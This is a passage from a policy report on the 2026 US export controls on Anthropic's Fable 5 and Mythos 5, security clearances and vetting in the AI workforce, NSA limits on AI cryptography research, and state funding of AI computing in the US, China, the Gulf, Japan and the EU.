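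The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter that day, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July. It also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could perhaps comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

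### The legal argument

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To restrict Anthropic's customers, the government also had to treat answering a query as an export.

Section 4817 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned whether the department had followed the Act's procedure. They asked about the interagency consultation and public notice that the section requires before officials identify a technology for control. Mayer Brown also raises a problem of definition, because the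 Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

The government can reply that interim controls would be little use if officials had to finish the whole procedure first. It can also argue that a model able to write working attack code contains information for developing cyber-weapons. These replies are strongest for the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and weaker for a chat service that most people use for other things.

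Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence by letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, and did not identify any military-intelligence use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that BIS has regularly sent such letters to American chip exporters about dealings with specific customers in China, but a letter covering all foreigners was new.

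One argument for the wide scope is that a licence requirement for China and Russia alone might be easy to evade, since a foreign intelligence service can use an account in a friendly country. There was also public evidence that such users were interested in Anthropic's products, because the company had itself linked the 2025 espionage campaign to the Chinese state. Evidence published in July, after the dispute, supports the concern about what leading models could do if their safeguards failed. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute of an attack on a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their outer safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has a factual basis but knows of no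 precedent for using such a finding to restrict every country at once.

The government's case is weakest on whether remote use is an export at all. BIS had told companies for years that remote use was not, and its opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act suggests the same, because Congress would have little reason to grant BIS a power it already had. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model's technology.

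The government's best reply is that if a rival can distill Fable from its answers, as Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing with its models, then access to the answers gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is good, although distillation may now be quicker and more useful than that kind of reconstruction.

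Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the exported technology is the model's answer. If Fable's answer explains to a foreign user how to develop a controlled item, the company has clearly released that information. A rule on this basis could forbid particular answers, but it is harder to see how it could forbid a whole model, since most of the model's answers have nothing to do with the control list. Rozenshtein thinks a general ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

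The Commerce Department had few better options. GAO's finding means that classification 4E091 was still formally in force, although the Harvard essay dismisses it on the grounds that BIS had rescinded it in 2025. But using it would have embarrassed an administration that had promised to abolish it, and it would have covered only the weights. Sanctions law goes further in one respect, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. However, its main statute protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that this includes a model's answers.

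Anthropic never sued over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Legion, an American company with software developers in Canada, had built Fable 5 into its products for drafting and managing legal cases, and its Canadian staff lost access. The company argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which ended the harm Legion had complained of.

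A letter limited to the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis. But it would have covered almost none of Fable's users, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and it would have mainly affected the company's foreign engineers.

### The executive order and the pre-release review

The government already had a voluntary way to examine new models. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release so that officials can check them for cybersecurity and national-security risks. The review can take up to 30 days. HSF Kramer stresses that the order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence, permit or clearance.

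The review applies to "covered frontier models", those whose abilities may pose a heightened cybersecurity risk. The order left the criteria to officials, who use a classified test of cyber capability. It also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the rest of the framework was due by 1 August. The administration finalised it that month, with an exemption for open-weight models.

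Fable 5 went through a similar process before its release. Anthropic gave the government early access to the model and worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The Commerce Department still imposed controls three days after the launch. Taking part in a review therefore does not protect a developer from an export order, at least if someone finds a new problem afterwards.

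Refusing to take part may be riskier still. HSF Kramer advises that the threat of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation", whatever the order calls the process. No law punishes a developer for declining a review, but the Commerce Department has shown it can remove a product from the market in one evening. A company that expects to need the department's goodwill therefore has a strong reason to cooperate. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic lost its models after turning down a request it was legally free to refuse.

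Anthropic's promises at the end of June went beyond the order. It offered the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, access to that model's safeguards, and help from Anthropic's technical staff with testing. It also promised computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The company presented the promises as an extension of work it had been doing for nearly two years. But it made them on the day the controls ended, and Lutnick had mentioned a commitment on future releases in the letters that eased and then lifted the controls. It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic would have offered anyway.

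In a similar case, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but did not issue an export order. OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to its approved users, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. It also said that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

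Both companies were now using what officials called trusted-partner release, in which a model goes first to organisations that the government has accepted. Anthropic's list was part of a legal order, and the company could have faced penalties for giving Mythos 5 to a foreign person who was not on it. OpenAI limited its release at the government's request. In both cases, a company that was not on the list had to wait and had no published criteria for applying.

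Releasing a model in stages makes sense for security because the partners can use it to find and repair weaknesses in power grids, banks and other important systems before attackers have anything comparable. But the advantage goes first to Americans. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the allied businesses and public bodies that lost the two models had no remedy under their contracts, and they recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access in advance. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that export controls could be justifiable for a model with strong offensive abilities and weak safeguards. They think the sudden shutdown did more harm, because it taught foreign customers that American models are unreliable and gave them a reason to try open-weight ones.

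Anthropic did not object to government power over releases in principle. A few days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The administration was already in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. These facts do not prove that the order was a punishment, but without published criteria Anthropic's competitors could not tell whether they would be treated the same way.

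Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category in the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer could then check its models against the same criteria before release. Rozenshtein would go further and have Congress decide whether frontier models should need licences, and under what standards.

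## Security clearances and personnel vetting

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Export law is one way the US government can decide who works on advanced AI. The government can also keep its tests secret, reserve some research for people with security clearances, and help companies investigate their staff.

### Clearances, checks and licences

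A personal security clearance covers classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, must sponsor the applicant. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information their job requires.

An organisation needs a facility clearance before it can carry out a classified contract. To get one, it must have a sponsor, and its senior managers need personal clearances. Officials also examine its owners, directors and foreign investors. To keep classified material on its premises, the organisation also needs secure rooms and computers that meet government standards.

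A public-trust check is for government staff and contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified material, such as tax or health records. Passing one does not give access to classified information. Private companies can set their own rules for vetting staff, within employment law.

An employer applies for a deemed-export licence for one foreign employee at a time. According to Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security, the application includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass on the controlled technology. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until officials grant the licence.

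| | Who can get it | Usual time | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal clearance | A US citizen with a sponsor | Several months; Top Secret can take a year or more | Classified information needed for the job |
| Facility clearance | A US organisation with a sponsor | Several months; longer with foreign owners | Classified contracts |
| Public-trust check | Government staff and contractors, sometimes including non-citizens | Weeks to months | Sensitive unclassified data and systems |
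| Company vetting | Anyone the company wants to employ | Days to weeks | Whatever the company decides, such as unreleased models |
| Deemed-export licence | An employer, on behalf of one foreign national | Officially up to 90 days, sometimes longer | The technology named in the licence |

US permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rule but normally cannot get a security clearance. A clearance requirement therefore excludes more people than the export rules do.

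### Citizenship and the AI workforce

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits clearances to US citizens whose history shows loyalty to the United States. A foreign citizen usually owes legal duties to another state, and American investigators cannot easily check records or interview former neighbours abroad, especially in a hostile country.

The order has a narrow exception for foreigners with rare expertise. An agency can give them limited access for a particular project if investigators can check the past ten years of their lives. They may see only what the United States would release to their home country, so a citizen of China could see very little. Naturalised Americans can get clearances, although close relatives abroad may count against them.

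A citizenship rule matters more in AI than in most industries. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Khawam and Schnabel. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker found that 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences worldwide had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

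These figures don't measure how many people a clearance requirement would exclude. The 70 per cent includes Americans who studied abroad and researchers who have since become US citizens. The share of non-citizens is probably well below that, but the companies don't publish it.

### A secret test for new models

A secret test determines which models fall under the voluntary pre-release review. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes the June 2026 executive order as calling it a "classified benchmarking process". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, three agencies had 60 days to design it: the Treasury, CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for breaking codes and intercepting communications.

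The White House announced that the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or who had seen them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Keeping the test secret avoids showing attackers which abilities officials fear most, and makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to score just below the threshold. But a small developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered. The chip rules are much easier to follow, since anyone can calculate a chip's total processing performance from its published specifications. The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the role of the NSA's director, who can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. A developer who disagreed with a decision would have no published definition to cite.

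### The NSA and cryptography research

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages and payments private and to prove that they are genuine. Researchers test it by trying to break it and usually publish what they find. AI companies were still publishing such findings in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital-signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

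Later findings were more serious. On 2 December the NSA and US technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than experts had believed. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

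The companies did not mention a pause in research or clearances, but the press had already reported a pause. *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google had stopped too, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), Axios reported the same day that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

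Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had shared with the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need US clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and ordinary customers would be less able to use commercial models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

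On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The agency could regard its statement as true even if it had stopped one narrow line of research. The pause is likely, because several news organisations reported it and neither company denied it in the joint statement. The clearance requirement was still a proposal.

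OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but a few months of secrecy could still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, and an attacker who learned the methods before then would have easier targets. This is a good reason to hide known weaknesses but a weaker reason to stop looking for others, since defenders also need to know which systems to replace. The two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making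 similar discoveries.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI is not necessarily a lead in code-breaking. The other source said that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers at the companies, who would then have no right to read their own work.

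### Foreign staff at companies and national laboratories

Before the June executive order, administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models altogether. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that industry objections kept the idea out of the order. Ten days after the order, the letter to Anthropic briefly had much the same effect at that company as the proposed ban would have had.

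In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October. The help they may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting", threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres. The published text doesn't require companies to accept help or their employees to have clearances. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the public can't see the whole policy.

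In January 2026 eleven senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. The Energy Department oversees 17 of these laboratories, which do both open science and nuclear-weapons research, and runs the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. The senators argued that Chinese law can force citizens to help the intelligence services and that the state can threaten people abroad. They said no background check can deal with this, because even an honest researcher might later come under pressure. They also cited a House investigation that found thousands of papers with Chinese co-authors and Chinese researchers in sensitive fields such as AI.

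The argument about pressure is serious, but vulnerability to pressure does not depend on citizenship alone. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be just as vulnerable, and the ban would not cover that person. The count of joint papers is weaker evidence, since scientists write papers to publish them and most contain no secrets.

The "China Initiative" also shows the harm of treating Chinese origin as a sign of guilt. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to Navy Times (2026). The Pentagon is now turning to AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for clearances, told Navy Times that such tools should only support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

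### Small companies, universities and open projects

Critics argue that clearance requirements favour large companies. A big company can pay for secure buildings, wait months for decisions and give the restricted work to employees who are citizens. A start-up may have only one person who can do the work. Universities depend on foreign students and open publication, and an open project may not know who its contributors are.

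The argument about cost is sound for classified contracts. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the clearance system cannot bring in outside AI experts quickly enough for a national-security crisis, even when the government wants them. A small company seeking its first clearance faces the same delay, with fewer other projects to support it while it waits.

However, German (2026) describes a handful of start-ups that have entered this market and helped the government use AI securely. Large companies can also be excluded. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, after the company demanded assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

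Universities that do classified work usually do it in separate institutions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, runs Lincoln Laboratory for defence research. A clearance requirement would therefore still allow a few rich universities access, but exclude most doctoral students and anyone whose career depends on publishing.

The critics' claim is almost certainly correct for open projects. Volunteers may live in dozens of countries and use false names, and they have no employer to sponsor them for a clearance. Even if every volunteer had a clearance, the project could not publish classified results, and it exists to publish its work. But no clearance rule currently applies to ordinary work on open-weight models, and the administration exempted those models from the pre-release review.

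It is also uncertain how much the restricted work matters to developing leading models, since a company can train one without doing any code-breaking. In the cryptography case, the reported pauses applied to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while universities, small companies and foreign competitors could continue. If the NSA later allows only cleared teams to resume, the three companies could regain an advantage, since they have the strongest models and can more easily afford the clearances.

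The proposed limits on customers might affect outsiders more than the clearances themselves do. A university cryptographer needs no clearance to study a public cipher, but may need a strong model to make progress. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An outside researcher could instead use an open-weight model, which would be somewhat weaker but not subject to those safeguards.

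The clearest advantage large companies have at present is information. Three of them saw a draft of the pre-release framework, while other developers must guess what the secret test measures. The advantage is modest because the review is voluntary, but it would grow if officials made the review compulsory and kept the test secret.

### Espionage at AI companies

Proven theft is part of the case for stricter vetting. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese citizen, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding had copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies.

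Other incidents are less well documented. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military. Lotz mentions a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. In its December statement, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people.

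In the filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Companies list many remote risks in such filings, but the attempts to get jobs under false identities had already happened.

The companies have responded with their own measures, according to a *Financial Times* investigation cited by Constantin. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates public meeting rooms from private ones. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI group works.

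*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat security at AI companies as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. A company has less reason than the government to spend money on preventing a theft that would mainly harm the country. But the known cases are a stronger argument for better vetting than for a ban on foreigners. A nationality check does little to stop an applicant with a false American identity, while a thorough background check might reveal that the identity is false. Ding's secret business ties were a much more specific warning than citizenship, which Ding shared with many honest colleagues.

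### Vetting by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose that companies match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. They base the idea on the "technology control plan", written rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have used such plans for decades.

Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would face a review of their "substantive contacts". This term from US arms export rules covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. The few people able to copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to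 a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continued checks. Companies would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

Employment law makes some of this vetting difficult. If a company in California pays an outside investigator to report on an applicant, the applicant can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the applicant. Khawam and Schnabel think the vetting help in NSPM-11 could solve the problem, because the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. But a rejected engineer might then never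 learn the reason or have a chance to correct a mistake.

Some nationality limits would remain. The export rules let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but have no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. The arms rules are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests but let those staff use the models for other work.

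The proposal would not fully satisfy the senators, because someone can pass every check and come under pressure a year later. Repeated checks and records of model use reduce this danger but don't remove it. Chinese researchers would still face more scrutiny than most of their colleagues, because visits home and calls to relatives count as contacts. But they could pass the review, which would be impossible under a ban.

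Risk-based vetting would suit a company with a legal department and a few hundred sensitive positions. A small start-up could adopt a simpler version, especially with government help. An open-weight project could vet the people who train its model, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot vet the people who download them.

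## State-backed capital and the conditions attached to it

Export licences and security clearances determine who may take part in an AI project. Many governments now also pay part of the project's cost, and the conditions they attach can determine who owns the machines, who may use them and which foreign suppliers the builder may choose.

### What a government gets for its money

The main forms of state money differ in what the government receives in return.

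| Form | What the government provides | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money that the recipient keeps | The promised project |
| Loan | Money for a fixed period | Repayment with interest, often below the market rate |
| Guarantee | A promise to pay a lender if the borrower can't | Sometimes a fee |
| Equity stake | Money for shares | Part-ownership, and sometimes votes |
| Defence or research contract | Payment for work | A service, product or result |
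| Sovereign wealth fund investment | The state's savings | A financial return, and often closer ties with the company |
| Public land or power | A site or cheap electricity | Rent, local jobs or computing time |

A government can also promise to buy computing time before a data centre exists. This purchase contract works partly like a guarantee, because the builder can show banks that some of its income is certain.

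### The United States and China

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in promised grants to Intel into a stake of just under 10 per cent. Of that money, $5.7 billion was unpaid funding under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for secure production of military chips. The government now gains if Intel's shares rise, but it has no seat on the board. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, the government can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, which discourages a sale. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed preliminary terms for a smaller stake, worth up to $150 million, in xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for chipmaking.

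These stakes support the supply of chips but don't provide computing time. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme for science, provides computing time mainly to government scientists and their partners. It launched in November 2025, and within a month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed cooperation agreements. The department also hosts two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee under a separate $1 billion partnership with the chip designer AMD. The companies involved supply the machines and capital, and share the computing time with the department. The department has also chosen four federal sites where private developers can build data centres.

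In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The sums are small for companies of this size. For OpenAI, $200 million is 0.4 per cent of its planned spending on compute for 2026. The contracts may matter more for their effect on which companies can sell to the government. In early 2026, for example, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts defence contractors' use of a supplier.

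China relies more on state investment funds. In May 2024 the Finance Ministry, state banks and other investors put 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) into the third round of the "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies. A related 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies followed in January 2025. Local governments subsidise computing directly. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies can spend on renting computing power.

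China increasingly makes state support conditional on using Chinese chips. According to press reports from November 2025, some provinces were halving electricity bills for data centres that used domestic chips, and the central government had told new state-funded data centres not to use foreign ones. The vouchers can help small firms, while the chip condition mainly helps Huawei and other Chinese chip designers.

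### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of capital and energy but needs American chips. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* explains that the United States had earlier restricted chip sales to the country because of its close ties to China. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw five gigawatts. G42, a state-backed technology group, is building the first one-gigawatt phase, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

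OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", in which Emirati money goes into both the Abu Dhabi site and OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States. Under the wider agreement, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its security rules with American ones, to keep chips from reaching other countries.

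G42 had already cut back its work with China under American pressure. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. G42 therefore had to give up a Chinese supplier to get American chips and capital, even though China was the UAE's largest trading partner.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In June 2025 US officials had not settled the security conditions for the chips or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. BIS later licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300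 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to an Emirati embassy statement in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. By July the Emirati government and certain companies no longer needed a licence for each purchase.

OpenAI is the main beneficiary of the first phase. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the site as under construction on 18 November 2026, with G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It projects a cost of $37.9 billion and about 2.02 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. The site has no publicly known quota for universities, small firms or open models. Abu Dhabi's public bodies have a separate, much smaller system, a $3.54 billion cloud that Oracle operates with just over 4,000 Nvidia chips.

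Abu Dhabi also owns stakes in companies that use such machines. MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created in May 2025, has a similar role there and plans a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

Some Emirati money goes to poorer countries. In February 2026, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university agreed with the American chip company Cerebras to build a national supercomputer in India. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Emirati capital will pay for the machine, which will be among India's most powerful AI systems. Because an American supplier is essential to the project, the United States keeps some influence over it.

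### Japan

In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by the 2030 financial year, through subsidies, investments and loan guarantees. Much of this is for chip factories. The government also planned to hold a "golden share" in Rapidus, a company founded to make advanced chips in Japan. This would let the government veto the company's major decisions.

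Japan's computing subsidies go mostly to domestic companies that own chips and rent out time on them. In April 2024 the economy ministry offered five of these companies up to 72.5 billion yen, with the largest amount for the cloud company Sakura Internet. A second programme, GENIAC, pays part of the computing bill for teams that train models. Its first group included the start-up Sakana AI and researchers from the University of Tokyo, so this money reaches small firms and universities, although the ministry chooses which ones.

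### Europe's planned gigafactories

The European Union wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running advanced models. EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, opened the competition to build them on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total.

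Most of the €30 billion advertised for the EU's AI gigafactories is private money that companies have not yet committed. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public part at €10 billion. The EU has committed about €1 billion from its current budget, and national governments must at least match it. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on a budget that the member states have not yet agreed. The committed EU money and the national match therefore come to roughly €2 billion, or 7 per cent of the total.

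The legal basis, Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), allows the EU to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, or to buy computing time of the same value in advance. The competition uses the second method. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU can commit up to:

0.17 × €4 billion = €680 million

The host country must at least match this. If it pays the same amount, the two together would be entitled to up to about a third of the machine's time. In practice they may get less, because the price of computing time also has to cover electricity and staff.

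The regulation makes the EU's own computing time free for public bodies, for the private innovation work of small and growing firms, and for industrial research funded by certain EU programmes. It also requires the organisers to reserve resources for EU-funded research. The EU "may", but does not have to, give free time to projects that develop open frontier models. These projects are chosen through a competition, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe must be able to use the results.

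The companies that run a gigafactory can sell the rest of its computing capacity. The competition allows large global cloud companies to be "anchor customers", whose early orders help make a site profitable. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the services these customers provide may fall outside the sites' sovereignty conditions. Europe could then help finance computing for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, companies it wants to depend on less.

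EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, had argued against this in March, asking for priority for European start-ups, small firms and research institutions, and prior approval for any use by companies from outside the EU. Under the regulation, such agreements need a public board's approval only if they might raise concerns about Europe's strategic interests or security. The argument for admitting the cloud companies is financial, because a site costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion and European demand may be too small at first to fill it. Open Future notes that bidders who rely on a few large customers must explain how they will attract a wider range of European ones.

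In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the organisers had postponed the deadline after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline of 12 November was still three weeks away. The organisers then extended the deadline for one of the competition's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, citing national budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The deadline for the other part stayed at 3 December. By then, at least one group was preparing a bid, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

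The organisers expect to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months after that, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The sites will probably run on American chips. After a trade agreement with the United States, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give bidders easier access to hardware, according to Eunews (2026).

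### The Sovereign AI Index

The best overview of such projects is the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published the index in April 2026 and updated it in August with data up to June. It leaves out the United States and China, so its percentages describe only the rest of the world's spending.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it passes three tests. First, a government must have signed or published something that commits it to the project, and must contribute money, land, computing time or another resource. Second, the government must treat domestic AI as a strategic asset. Third, the project must be substantial, with at least $2 million of public money for computing or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, the index uses other evidence of scale, such as the number of chips. Computing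 projects count only if the machines are in the country or region. An ordinary purchase of access to a commercial model does not count.

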